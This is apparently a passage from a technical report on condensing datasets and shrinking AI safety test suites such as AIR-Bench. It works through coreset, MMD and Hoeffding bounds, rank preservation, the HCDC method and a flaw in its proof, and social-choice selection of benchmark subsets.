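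Tukan and colleagues prove guarantees that are narrower than their definition. One is that, for every point $x$ in a bounded region, the weighted subset has nearly the same average Gaussian similarity to $x$ as the full data. The subset therefore closely reflects where the data lie, but the theorem does not cover any model's answers.

Tukan and colleagues' other sampling guarantee applies to the distillation process itself. In each iteration, their algorithm draws points with probability proportional to the current loss and weights each one in inverse proportion to that probability. About $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ draws are enough to keep the error within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, but only for the loss at that iteration. They call the weighted sample a weak coreset because it covers a single query.

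For that query, the estimate is exact. If $\phi(q)$ is the loss on point $q$ and $\Phi$ is the total loss, the algorithm draws $q$ with probability $\phi(q)/\Phi$. With $m$ draws, each drawn point gets weight $\Phi/(m\,\phi(q))$, so each draw contributes $\Phi/m$ and the $m$ draws sum to $\Phi$. But calculating the probabilities requires the loss on every point, which already gives the total. The weights also don't keep the estimate accurate when the query changes. If an evaluator drew items in proportion to model D's failures in the invented suite, item 8 would never be drawn, because D passes it, and A would get a perfect score.

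### From gradient differences to loss

The bound behind DosCond, the one-step method of graph condensation, connects the gradient gap with the result of training. Write $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps of training on the synthetic graphs, and $\theta^*$ for the best possible weights. Jin and colleagues proved that

$$\min_{t<T} L_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta_t) - L_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta^*) \le \frac{\sqrt{2}M}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big\|\nabla L_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta_t) - \nabla L_{\mathcal{S}}(\theta_t)\big\| + \frac{R}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

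Here $M$ limits the size of the weights, and $R$ depends on the number and size of the synthetic graphs' features. If the synthetic gradients stay close to the real ones throughout training, the network reaches a low loss on the real graphs at some point. To justify matching only at the start, Jin and colleagues also assume that the gradient gap is largest at that point, so the initial gap can replace the average.

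The proof covers a simplified graph network without non-linear layers, although the method also worked with a standard non-linear one. The bound applies to the best training step, which may not be the last, and finding that step requires checking the loss on real data. These limits are not a serious problem for someone training a network. But an evaluator tests a model whose weights someone else has already chosen, and the bound only limits the loss for weights reached while training on $\mathcal{S}$.

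### Size grows with variety

All the results so far assume one fixed way of training. Luo and Xu (2025), in *Utility Boundary of Dataset Distillation*, asked how much synthetic data is needed when the training configuration (the optimiser, network architecture and other settings) can vary. For a single configuration, they show that the gap in test loss between a network trained on $k$ synthetic examples and one trained on real data is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{k}$ plus a fixed floor. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the part of this bound above the floor. The floor reflects the best match that $k$ synthetic points can achieve, so adding more examples eventually stops helping.

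Their coverage law extends this to a family $\mathcal{A}$ of configurations. Two configurations are close if they change a network's weights in nearly the same way when given the same real data. Let $N(\mathcal{A}, r)$ be the smallest number of groups of radius $r$ that cover the family. Above the floor, the worst gap then scales as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log N(\mathcal{A}, r)}{k}}.$$

For a given error, the required $k$ therefore grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clearly different configurations. Going from 10 to 100 configurations doubles $k$, and going from 100 to 10,000 doubles it again. Luo and Xu also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no distillation algorithm can avoid this growth if the configurations are well separated.

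The premises are demanding. Losses and weight updates must be bounded, small changes in configuration must cause only small changes in the updates, and training must bring different starting points together at a steady rate. Luo and Xu acknowledge that this last condition can fail in highly non-convex or adversarial training, and that their distance may miss changes in the meaning of the data. It is also unclear how the distance applies to different architectures, because it compares two configurations' updates at the same weights, and different architectures generally can't have the same weights. In their experiments, they replaced $\log N$ with the logarithm of the number of configurations.

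The experiments support the single-configuration law better than the coverage law. With a small convolutional network and 2 to 200 synthetic images, a straight line in $1/\sqrt{k}$ usually explained more than 85% of the variation in the gap. Across configurations, the predicted line explained 80% to 92% of the variation on MNIST's simple digit images, but less than 45% on CIFAR-100 for two of the four methods.

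A similar law for tests needs none of these premises. Suppose an evaluator draws $k$ items at random from a suite. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average can stray, the scores of all $M$ models on the sample are within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2k}}$$

of their scores on the full suite, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Groups of similar items do no harm here, because the target is the score on this particular suite and the draw itself is random. The models can be closed and can behave in any way at all, so long as nobody has adapted them to the items drawn.

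As in the coverage law, the required size grows with the logarithm of the number of models, but it is large even for a few models. AIR-Bench's response matrix covers 82 models and 5,694 items. Keeping the error to at most 0.05 for every model, with 95% confidence, takes 1,620 of those items, or 28% of the suite. With ten times as many models, it would take 2,080. One percent of the suite, 57 items, guarantees only that the error is at most 0.27. This bound is cautious, and the standard error for a single model on 57 items is at most 0.07.

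### Training on a set and testing with it

A set that is perfect for training can be useless as a test. Suppose the label is always $y = x_1 + x_2$, and the two features are uncorrelated, each with an average of 0 and an average square of 1. The best linear model has weights (1, 1). Chen and colleagues' construction can replace all the data with the single point $x = (1, 1)$, $y = 2$. Training on this point recovers the best model because the fitting procedure picks the smallest weights that fit it, which are (1, 1). But many other weights also fit the point perfectly, so a test on it can't distinguish them from the best model.

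Now use the point to test two finished models:

| Weights | Squared error on the synthetic point | Average squared error on the real data |
|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1) | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| (11, −9) | 0 | 200 |

The synthetic point ranks the terrible model first. The point worked for training because the fitting procedure determined everything about the model that the point did not. A finished model did not come from that procedure, so it can differ from the best model in ways the point does not detect.

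Gradient matching needs gradients and trajectory matching needs weights, but companies usually offer closed models through an interface that returns only text. Even with an open model, it is not obvious which gradient to match, because a judge scores a sampled answer as 0 or 1, and that score has no ordinary gradient with respect to the weights. An evaluator could instead match the gradient of the probability of a standard refusal, but a model can refuse in other words, or start with a refusal and then help.

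Condensed examples can't be used as test items either, because they are optimised feature vectors, not prompts. An evaluator could replace each vector with the prompt whose embedding is nearest, but the theorems about the vectors don't apply to those prompts.

*Algorithmic Guarantees for Distilling Supervised and Offline RL Datasets* (Gupta, Saket and Raghuveer, 2025) comes closer to what an evaluator needs, because its method matches the losses of finished models without training any. The method draws linear models at random, measures each one's average squared error on the real data, and tunes the synthetic data until each model has nearly the same error on both datasets. For data with $d$ features, matching about $d^2$ models, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to ensure that every linear model of bounded size has nearly the same error on both datasets, including models not used in the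 matching.

The figure of $d^2$ arises because the average squared error of a linear model depends on the data only through the averages of products of two columns, counting the label as a column. With $q = d + 1$ columns, there are $q(q+1)/2$ such averages, and each matched model gives one equation about them. In the earlier example with seven points, these are the averages of $x^2$, $xy$ and $y^2$. The two synthetic points had the right averages for $x^2$ and $xy$, but their average $y^2$ was 5,200 instead of about 81, so their loss was much higher. Matching the loss at three values of $\theta$ would have corrected this.

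The guarantee can fail when there are fewer matched models than averages. Gupta and colleagues construct a case in which the synthetic data give exactly the right error for every matched model, but an error that is off by at least $1/(2q)$ for another model.

Applying this to language models would require far more models than the 192 that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested. Those would be enough for at most 18 features, which give 19 columns and 190 averages, while text embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The theorem also requires models drawn at random in every direction. An evaluator can't draw language models this way because the available ones share much of their training data and many methods. Their failures are also unlikely to be linear in any features that an evaluator can measure.

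### An error bound for selected items

A few theorems concern evaluation itself. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) treats each metric in a large evaluation as a voter that ranks the alternatives, such as models. It proves upper and lower bounds on how many metrics a subset needs to represent every alternative fairly at each position in the rankings. But these subsets consist of whole metrics, and a single safety item gives much less information because it only separates the models that pass from those that fail.

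*Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) selects individual prompts. It rates a subset by adding up how similar each prompt in the full collection is to the closest selected prompt. A greedy algorithm, which always adds the prompt that raises this total most, reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible total for a subset of that size. This guarantee concerns how well the subset covers the collection's embeddings, and it implies nothing about a model's score unless similar prompts get similar answers.

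We can turn that condition into a bound. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of item $i$, and let $f_m(e)$ be the probability that model $m$ fails an item with embedding $e$. The model's expected failure rate on a suite of $n$ items is the average of $f_m(e_i)$ over those items. A reduced suite $S$ with weights $w_j$ estimates this rate as the sum of $w_j f_m(e_j)$ over the items in $S$.

A kernel $k(e, e')$ measures the similarity of two embeddings. It assigns each embedding a feature vector $\varphi(e)$, possibly with infinitely many entries, so that $k(e,e')$ is the inner product of $\varphi(e)$ and $\varphi(e')$. If $f_m$ belongs to the kernel's family of functions, $f_m(e)$ is the inner product of $\varphi(e)$ with a vector that represents the model. Averaging $f_m$ over items then amounts to averaging their feature vectors. The error of the reduced suite is therefore the inner product of the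 model's vector with the difference between two average feature vectors, one for the full suite and one for the reduced suite. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_m(e_i) - \sum_{j \in S} w_j f_m(e_j)\right| \le \|f_m\| \cdot \text{MMD}(S).$$

The norm $\|f_m\|$ is the length of the model's vector and measures how sharply its failures vary between similar prompts. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) is the distance between the two average feature vectors. *Scalable Bayesian Quadrature via Operator-Adapted Features* (2026) notes that much of the literature on estimating integrals from a few points relies on this link between the error of an average and how well the average features are approximated.

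In a suite of four items, three are copies of one prompt and the fourth is unrelated to them, so every similarity is 1 or 0. The suite's average feature vector is (0.75, 0.25). A reduced suite with one item of each kind and equal weights has the average (0.5, 0.5), which gives an MMD of about 0.35. If a model never fails the repeated prompt and fails the other 40% of the time, its failure function has a norm of 0.4, so the error is at most 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. The true failure rate is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.2, so the actual error is 0.1. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the MMD would be zero and the estimate would be exact for every model of this kind.

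Distribution matching is the part of condensation that carries over to tests. It reduces the distance between the average features of the full and condensed sets, measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Luo and Xu prove that, under their premises, a small MMD also implies a small gradient gap. An evaluator who selects a set of real items with a small MMD from the full suite gets a usable suite without computing gradients.

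### The norm of a new model

The bound is only as good as the limit on $\|f_m\|$, and a single pair of prompts can show that the norm is large. If every item has a similarity of 1 to itself, then

$$|f_m(e) - f_m(e')| \le \|f_m\|\sqrt{2 - 2k(e, e')}.$$

Two versions of a harmful request, one in plain English and one in an uncommon dialect, might have a similarity of 0.98. If a model always refuses the plain version and always helps with the other, its norm must be at least $1/\sqrt{0.04} = 5$. With an MMD of 0.05, the bound then allows an error of 0.25, which is too large for most purposes. AIR-Bench's reworded prompts form many such close pairs.

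A calibration model is one that has already answered the whole suite and is used to build the reduced one. For such a model, an evaluator can calculate the smallest norm of any function that reproduces its answers. This norm is $\sqrt{\mathbf{y}^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{y}}$, where $\mathbf{y}$ is the list of answers and $\mathbf{K}$ is the table of similarities, provided $\mathbf{K}$ has an inverse. A new model has answered only the reduced suite, and the smallest norm that fits those few answers can never be larger than the smallest norm that would fit its answers to the whole suite. The evaluator can therefore use the reduced suite to show that a new model's norm is large, but never that it is small. Small norms among past models don't guarantee a small norm for the next one, which may have a weakness to a kind of rewording that none of them had.

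The embedding may also miss things that affect the score, such as different scoring rules for two similarly worded prompts. Yao and colleagues partly address this by adding the correct answer and other scoring information to the text before they embed it. Whatever the embedding still misses adds error to the bound, as does the randomness of a model's answers, and both errors remain even when the MMD is zero.

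### How much careful selection gains

The MMD depends only on the embeddings and the weights, so an evaluator can calculate it before running any model. Careful selection can make it much smaller than random sampling does. In the experiments in *Kernel Thinning* (2021), an algorithm selected $\sqrt{n}$ of $n$ points, and the MMD shrank like $n^{-1/2}$, compared with $n^{-1/4}$ for a random sample of the same size. Ignoring constants, keeping 100 of 10,000 items would give an MMD of 0.01 instead of 0.1. *Generalized Kernel Thinning* (2021) also reports lower errors for the averages of single functions, on data with up to 100 dimensions.

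High dimensions make such gains harder to guarantee. The error bounds in *Bayesian Quadrature* (2026) contain the norm of the function and shrink like $N^{-\alpha/d}$, where $N$ is the number of points, $\alpha$ describes how smooth the function is, and $d$ is the dimension. Halving the bound therefore requires $2^{d/\alpha}$ times as many points, and doubling the dimension at the same smoothness squares that factor.

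A small MMD can also be misleading. A kernel that treats almost all prompts as similar gives a tiny MMD for nearly any subset, but it also gives a large norm to any model whose failure rate varies across those prompts. If the kernel treats all prompts as identical, the MMD is zero for every subset whose weights add up to 1, but the bound covers only models with the same failure rate on every prompt. The MMDs of two reduced suites are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same kernel.

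A small error in the overall score also does not imply small errors in its parts. Yao and colleagues point out that a subset can overestimate a model on some capabilities and underestimate it on others, so that the errors cancel in the average. They therefore measure the error within each capability before averaging. In a safety suite, errors could cancel in the same way if a subset were too easy on privacy and too hard on violence.

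Results for classical coresets suggest that selection will bring modest gains. *A Coreset Learning Reality Check* (Lu, Raff and Holt, 2023) compared six selection methods with uniform random sampling for logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label. The comparison used eight datasets of 24,000 to 4.5 million rows and up to 25 subset sizes, with each selection repeated 50 times. No method produced a model that matched the full data or separated the two classes on new data significantly better than random sampling did. Both versions of one method, OSMAC, came significantly closer than random sampling to the coefficients of the model fitted to all the data, but this advantage disappeared when Lu and colleagues weakened the penalty on large coefficients.

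Theory explains some of this. Lu and colleagues cite a proof that, without such a penalty, some datasets have no small coreset for logistic regression, and another that uniform sampling is nearly optimal when the penalty is strong enough. The rest seems to come from how researchers tested their methods. Earlier papers used at most three datasets each, and two of the most popular datasets happened to suit coresets. Many papers also compared a new method with only one or two older ones. Several methods in the study were significantly better than the weakest one but not significantly better than random sampling, so a paper that left out the random baseline could easily report progress.

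## Keeping models in the same order

All the error bounds so far concern scores. They protect the order of two models only if the models are far enough apart.

### One pair at a time

Let $F(a)$ be the score of model $a$ on the full suite and $R(a)$ its score on the reduced suite. The reduced suite keeps models $a$ and $b$ in order if

$$\big(F(a) - F(b)\big)\big(R(a) - R(b)\big) > 0.$$

The product is positive when both differences have the same sign, negative when the models swap order, and zero when either suite ties them. A reduced suite preserves the order if the condition holds for every pair that the full suite separates. With 77 models, there are up to 2,926 such pairs.

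Score errors limit which pairs can swap. Suppose every score is off by at most $e$, and $a$ beats $b$ on the full suite by more than $2e$. In the worst case, $a$ loses $e$ and $b$ gains $e$, so

$$R(a) - R(b) \ge \big(F(a) - e\big) - \big(F(b) + e\big) = F(a) - F(b) - 2e > 0.$$

Any two models more than $2e$ apart therefore keep their order. This is the margin rule. It gives no guarantee for closer pairs.

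For AIR-Bench, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that a random sample of 1,620 items keeps all 82 scores within 5 points of their full-benchmark values. Any two models more than 10 points apart then stay in order. The 22 models in the original AIR-Bench study scored between 15% and 89%. If they were evenly spaced, neighbours would be about 3.5 points apart, and the bound would cover only models at least three places apart. With 57 items, the error limit rises to 27 points, so the bound covers only models more than 54 points apart.

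The rule is cautious because it allows for the two errors being in opposite directions. In the invented suite, using only items 2, 3, 4 and 7 raised A's score by 0.125, left B's unchanged and lowered C's and D's by 0.375. The largest error was 0.375, so the rule requires a gap of more than twice that, 0.75, and no two of the four models are that far apart. The models stayed in the same order anyway because the errors mostly widened the gaps between their scores.

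An error that all models share can't change their order, so we can replace $2e$ with the difference between the highest and lowest errors, which is never larger. For items 2, 4, 5 and 6, the errors run from −0.25 to +0.125, a difference of 0.375. Models A and D are 0.5 apart, so they must stay in the same order. B and C are only 0.125 apart, and they swapped.

### Two models and 57 items

The margin rule covers the worst case, but we can also calculate how often a random sample ranks two close models correctly. Suppose model A passes and model B fails on 4% of items, B passes and A fails on 2%, and they get the same result on the rest. Their results differ on 6% of items, and A's pass rate is 2 percentage points higher.

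On a random item, A's result minus B's is 1, −1 or 0, with an average of 0.02 and a variance of $0.06 - 0.02^2 = 0.0596$. On 57 items, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0596/57} \approx 0.032$. The true gap is 0.62 standard deviations above zero, so A scores higher about 73% of the time under the normal approximation.

This approximation ignores ties, which are common in such a small sample. Calculated exactly, the chance of the right order is 63%, of a tie 19% and of the wrong order 18%. If all 21 neighbouring pairs in a ranking of 22 models were like this one, we should expect about four to swap and another four to tie.

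Testing both models on the same items makes it easier to rank them correctly. If each answered its own random sample of 57 items and both scored around 50%, the right model would come out ahead only 58% of the time. About 400 shared items are enough to rank this pair correctly 95% of the time. Combining the margin rule with Hoeffding's inequality would require about 21,900 items, nearly four times as many as the suite contains.

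The number of items needed rises quickly as the gap between models shrinks. If A were only 1 point better and the models still disagreed on 6% of items, 95% reliability would take about 1,600 items.

### What a high correlation can hide

A rank correlation combines all pairs into one number, including pairs that almost any sample would order correctly. When ten models swapped places in pairs, first with second, third with fourth and so on, rho was still 0.94. With 66 models, the squared differences in rank add up to 66 and

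$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 66}{66(66^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6}{4355} \approx 0.9986.$$

Kendall's tau between the full and condensed suites' rankings of the 66 models is high, at 0.97, because only 33 of the 2,145 pairs of models change order. But those 33 are all neighbouring pairs, and they make up more than half of the 65 neighbouring pairs in the ranking. The top two models are among those that swap, so a buyer who picks the winner on the condensed suite picks the wrong model.

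For $n$ models, the formula is $1 - 6/(n^2 - 1)$, so adding models raises the correlation even when neighbouring models are just as badly ordered. Two studies with different numbers of models can therefore report different correlations for equally good reduced suites. Studies would be more informative if they reported the share of model pairs in the right order separately for score gaps of, say, under 2 points, 2 to 5 points and over 5 points.

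### Ranking network designs on condensed data

Researchers who condense training data also need to keep models in the same order. In architecture search, an engineer compares many network designs to find the best one. Training every candidate on the full data takes a lot of computation, so the engineer trains them on a condensed set and hopes that the best design still ranks first.

Early results were encouraging, with gradient matching reaching a rank correlation of 0.79 on 720 simple image networks. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test in *DC-BENCH*. They sampled 100 networks from NAS-Bench-201, a database of 15,625 larger designs with known accuracy, and trained each on several small versions of the image dataset CIFAR-10. They then ranked the networks by accuracy on 10,000 held-out images.

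| Training data | Rank correlation | True accuracy of the top-ranked network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | −0.06 | 91.9 |
| K-center | 0.11 | 91.8 |
| Gradient matching (DC) | −0.19 | 86.4 |
| Gradient matching with altered images (DSA) | −0.37 | 73.5 |
| Distribution matching (DM) | −0.37 | 92.2 |
| Kernel method (KIP) | −0.50 | 92.9 |
| Trajectory matching (TM) | −0.09 | 73.5 |
| All training images | 0.75 | 93.5 |

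Every condensation method produced a negative correlation. Even with the full training data, the correlation was only 0.75, partly because Cui and colleagues shortened the networks from 15 repeated blocks to 3 during the search. The kernel method got the order most wrong, yet its top-ranked network was better than the top-ranked network from any other small dataset. Ranking a good network first is therefore weak evidence that a method preserves the order.

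Some later papers reused the 720 simple networks. *Data-to-Model Distillation* (2024) found that every method it compared, including random images, ranked them reliably. *Decomposed Distribution Matching in Dataset Condensation* (2024) reported a better rank correlation than plain distribution matching on the same kind of search. If random images rank these networks well, a high correlation may reflect how easy the networks are to tell apart rather than the quality of the condensed data.

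Graph condensation gives less extreme results. Gong and colleagues ranked 480 variants of one graph network. Randomly chosen nodes gave a correlation of 0.64, GCond 0.66 and DosCond 0.20. MSGC, which condenses a graph into several sparse ones, did best at 0.78.

They also checked how many of the best designs stayed at the top when they condensed the citation graph Cora. None of the true top five was in MSGC's top five. No method kept more than one of the top five, or more than ten of the top twenty. In the main comparison, though, the design ranked first on the full graph reached 82.5% accuracy, and the design ranked first by each method came within about one point of that. Many designs near the top were almost equally good, so ranking them in the wrong order lowered the chosen design's accuracy only slightly.

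One reason why condensed data lose the order is that they favour the network used to make them. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Dataset Condensation for Faster Hyperparameter Search*, condensed the Ogbn-arxiv graph three times, each time with a different network, and then trained all three networks on each result. These are the test accuracies, in percent:

| Network used to condense | GCN | SGC | GIN |
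|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.3 | 59.2 | 42.2 |
| SGC | 59.2 | 60.5 | 39.0 |
| GIN | 47.5 | 43.6 | 59.1 |

Each network ranks first on the graph it helped make. Only one can be best on the real graph, so at least two of the three rankings have the wrong winner.

Ding and colleagues also proved that, for simplified networks without non-linear layers, a condensed graph can match one network's gradients perfectly and still produce the wrong weights when another network is trained on it. If the graph is condensed using GIN and then used to train GCN, they estimate that the relative error in the weights is at least about one plus the average number of neighbours per node.

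A safety suite could have a similar bias without condensation. For example, test items taken from attacks that worked on one company's models may make those models look worse than equally unsafe models from competitors.

### Condensing data to keep a ranking

Ding and colleagues then tried to preserve the order of models directly. Their method, hyperparameter-calibrated dataset condensation (HCDC), creates a small synthetic validation set, which is used to compare trained networks rather than to train them. This set is therefore closer to a reduced test suite than the condensed training graphs are.

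A hyperparameter $\lambda$ is a setting that somebody chooses before training, such as the type of network. Let $L^*_{\mathcal{T}}(\lambda)$ be the validation loss on real data after training on real data with setting $\lambda$, and let $L^*_{\mathcal{S}}(\lambda)$ be the same for condensed data. Ding and colleagues call the condensed data calibrated if, for any two different settings,

$$\big(L^*_{\mathcal{T}}(\lambda_1) - L^*_{\mathcal{T}}(\lambda_2)\big)\big(L^*_{\mathcal{S}}(\lambda_1) - L^*_{\mathcal{S}}(\lambda_2)\big) > 0.$$

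This is the earlier condition for a pair of models, with losses in place of scores. It can't hold for settings that tie on the real data, so we have to exempt ties here too.

The definition compares whole trained networks, which gives an optimiser little to work with. HCDC instead uses the hypergradient, the change in the final validation loss for a small change in $\lambda$. Ding and colleagues approximate it as

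$$\nabla_\lambda L^* \approx -\left[\frac{\partial^2 L^{\text{train}}}{\partial\lambda\,\partial\theta^\top}\right]\left[\frac{\partial^2 L^{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\theta^\top}\right]^{-1}\nabla_\theta L^{\text{val}}.$$

The last factor describes how the validation loss changes with the network's weights $\theta$, and the rest describes how the trained weights change with the setting. The middle matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so inverting it exactly is impractical. HCDC instead approximates the inverse with the first terms of a series.

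The objective is to make the real and condensed hypergradients point in the same direction:

$$\min_{\mathcal{S}} \sum_{\lambda} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_\lambda L^*_{\mathcal{T}}(\lambda),\, \nabla_\lambda L^*_{\mathcal{S}}(\lambda)\big)\Big)$$

HCDC also matches gradients, but with respect to the settings instead of the weights, so the settings must be able to change gradually. When the candidates are separate designs, HCDC blends them into one large network and treats the proportions of the blend as the setting.

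The algorithm works as follows:

1. Condense the training data with a standard method and leave the result fixed.
2. Fill a small synthetic validation set with random values.
3. Take one candidate setting and train a network with it on the condensed training set.
4. At regular intervals, compute both hypergradients. Move the setting a small step in the direction that lowers the synthetic validation loss, and adjust the synthetic validation examples so that the hypergradients align better.
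5. Repeat from step 3 for the other candidates, and go through the whole list several times.

Step 4 traces a path from each candidate towards a setting with low loss. Ding and colleagues assume that all the paths end at the same optimum, or at equivalent ones. Any two candidates are then connected through the optimum, so $p$ candidates need only $p$ paths instead of one for every pair.

### A gap in the proof

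Ding and colleagues state a theorem that aligned hypergradients are equivalent to calibration if the space of settings is connected (in one piece) and compact (closed and bounded). One direction of the equivalence, that calibration implies aligned hypergradients, is sound. If the two hypergradients point in different directions at some setting, some small step lowers one loss and raises the other, so the two losses rank those nearby settings differently.

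The other direction is false. Suppose the settings lie on a line, and the losses at three successive points are:

| | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Condensed data | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If straight lines connect the points, both losses rise from the first point to the middle and fall from the middle to the last, so their slopes have the same sign on both segments. But the last setting has a lower loss than the first on the real data and a higher loss on the condensed data. The condensed loss rises too much and falls too little, and matching only the direction of the slopes doesn't prevent this.

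The slopes have a break at the middle point, and rounding off the peak makes them zero there, so the angle between them is undefined. A two-dimensional example avoids this problem. Take a U-shaped region and let the real loss equal the height $y$, with $y = 0$ where the two arms begin. Let the condensed loss also equal $y$, except in the right arm, where it is $y + y^2$. Both gradients point straight up everywhere and are never zero. A setting at height 1.5 in the left arm has a loss of 1.5 on both datasets. A setting at height 1 in the right arm has a real loss of 1 and a condensed loss of 2, so the two settings swap order.

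The mistake is in the paper's appendix. The proof adds up the slopes along a path between two settings, which correctly gives the difference in loss. It then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the square roots of the slopes, which works only if the slopes are never negative. In the three-point example, the slopes on the second segment are −2 and −1, which have no real square roots.

The theorem would hold with the added premise that any two candidates are connected by a path along which the real loss only rises or only falls. If the hypergradients are aligned, the condensed loss then rises or falls with the real loss along the whole path, so both losses rank the two candidates in the same order.

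HCDC's paths don't meet this premise because they run from one candidate down to the shared optimum and back up to another. Suppose the real losses along such a path are 3, 0 and 2, and the condensed losses are 1, 0 and 2. The slopes have the same sign on both parts of the path, but the two candidates swap ranks.

Matching the lengths of the hypergradients as well as their directions would also preserve the order. If the hypergradients are equal everywhere, the two losses differ only by a constant, so every pair keeps its order. This was true of the seven-point example with respect to its single weight. If the hypergradients differ by at most $\delta$ along a path of length $\ell$ connecting a pair, the pair's gap under one loss is within $\delta\ell$ of its gap under the other. As a gradient version of the margin rule, any pair with a real gap of more than $\delta\ell$ therefore keeps its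 order.

### How well HCDC works

HCDC can work without a valid guarantee, and its measured results are good. On CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues followed the design of the DC-BENCH test, using 100 networks and reducing the training set to 50 images per class, or one percent of its images. The five standard condensation methods gave rank correlations from −0.33 to −0.07, while HCDC gave 0.74. On CIFAR-100, the standard methods gave −0.28 to −0.08, and HCDC gave 0.63.

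In DC-BENCH, training on all the images gave only 0.75. If Ding and colleagues measured against the same reference ranking, HCDC's average of 0.74 is close to the best possible result on this test. However, HCDC's result varied a lot between runs, with a spread of 0.21 around that average. The network it ranked first on CIFAR-10 reached 92.9%, compared with 93.5% for the best candidate.

For graphs, the candidates were 80 versions of the filter that determines how a network combines information from neighbouring nodes. These are some of the rank correlations:

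| Graph | Size | Random nodes | GCond-X (no edges) | GCond | HCDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.9% | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Cora | 3.6% | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | 0.1% | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | 0.5% | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Reddit | 0.1% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Reddit | 0.5% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.87 |

HCDC has the highest correlation in every row. GCond beats random nodes on Cora and Reddit but not on Ogbn-arxiv, even though networks trained on its condensed graph there were clearly more accurate than those trained on random nodes.

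GCond-X does worst everywhere, although its accuracy was close to GCond's in most of the earlier comparisons. Its condensed data has no edges. The candidate networks differ in their filters, which work on a graph's edges, so without edges many of them do nearly the same thing. Dropping the edges hardly affected the accuracy of one network but ruined the comparison between networks. The same could happen to a safety suite that drops the few items on which leading models differ.

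A better ranking didn't always lead to a better choice. On Reddit at 0.1%, the filters chosen with HCDC and with random nodes both reached 92.1% on average, compared with 94.1% for a filter optimised on the whole graph.

HCDC also made the search faster. One search algorithm took 1,492 seconds on the full image data and 119 seconds on HCDC's condensed data. These times cover only the search. The network found using the condensed data had 92.3% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for the one found using the full data.

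Newer papers on small synthetic datasets don't always measure whether models stay in the same order. *ShapeCond* (2026) condensed 5,878 recordings of human movement to 60 and used them to search through 432 networks. The chosen network reached 95.3%, compared with 96.1% for a search on all the data. This doesn't show whether the other 431 were in the right order. *Synthics* (2026), which generates artificial datasets instead of condensing real ones, compares rankings of 20 configurations and reports regret, the performance lost by using the top-ranked configuration instead of the best one. Regret would suit a buyer of language models too, since ranking two nearly equal models in the wrong order loses almost no performance.

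### Retrained networks and finished models

In all these experiments, the candidates train on the small dataset before being ranked, so the ranking depends on how each design learns from it. Finished language models never train on the test suite. HCDC was not built to rank them, and its results don't show that it could.

HCDC also relies on moving gradually from one candidate to another. The filters vary along a few continuous numbers, and a blended network connects separate image model designs. Two language models from different companies have no shared setting that turns one into the other, so there is no hypergradient to match.

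A laboratory that compares versions of its own model is closer to HCDC's situation. For example, it might vary the share of refusal examples in the training data and look for the safest version.

The pairwise condition and the margin rule have no such restrictions. They apply to any table of scores, however the models came about.

### Choosing whole benchmarks

Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many rankings into one, offers a way to preserve rankings without training. Procaccia and colleagues treat each metric as a voter that ranks the models, and they define two properties for a subset of metrics.

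Positional representation protects models from being overlooked when a subset of metrics is chosen. For a group size $g$ and every $r$, if at least $\ell g$ metrics in the full collection rank a model among the top $r$, at least $\ell$ metrics in the subset must do so too. With $g = 10$, a model that comes first on 23 of 100 metrics must come first on at least two of the chosen ones. Given $n$ metrics and $m$ models, a greedy algorithm finds such a subset with at most about $(n/g)\log m$ metrics, and in the worst case no method can find a much smaller one.

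This property doesn't stop a subset from favouring a model. A model in the top ten on only 10 of 100 metrics could be in the top ten on every chosen metric. Positional proportionality rules this out. It requires the share of metrics that rank a model among the top $r$ to be the same in the subset as in the full collection, to within $\varepsilon$, for every model and every $r$. A subset of at most

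$$\frac{\log(2m)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

metrics can always achieve this, and some collections require a size of the same order. In the hard cases that Procaccia and colleagues construct, the models come in pairs, and on each metric a coin flip decides which of the two is ahead. Near-ties are again the difficulty.

Proportionality also limits how much the overall ranking can change. Suppose each model earns points for its position on each metric, from 1 for first place to 0 for last, and we average its points across metrics. Procaccia and colleagues prove that every model's average on the subset is within $\varepsilon$ of its average on the full collection. By the margin rule, two models whose averages differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ keep their order.

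For actual benchmarks, the bound is weak. With 77 models and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it allows a subset of up to 504 metrics, while Spagliardi and colleagues had six safety suites to choose from. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, has an official "lite" version with 24 of 141 metrics. For 120 models and 24 metrics, the bound gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.48, so it guarantees the order only of models at almost opposite ends of the scale.

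Searching a particular collection for a good subset works better than the bound suggests. Procaccia and colleagues found subsets of BIG-bench and HELM, two collections of language-model tests, that were smaller and more proportional than the official lite versions.

The method can also preserve the balance between groups of metrics, such as those in one language or at one difficulty level. It then requires each group's share of the subset to be within $\varepsilon$ of its share of the full collection. An evaluator could use this to keep the shares of privacy and violence tests in a smaller safety suite close to those in the full suite.

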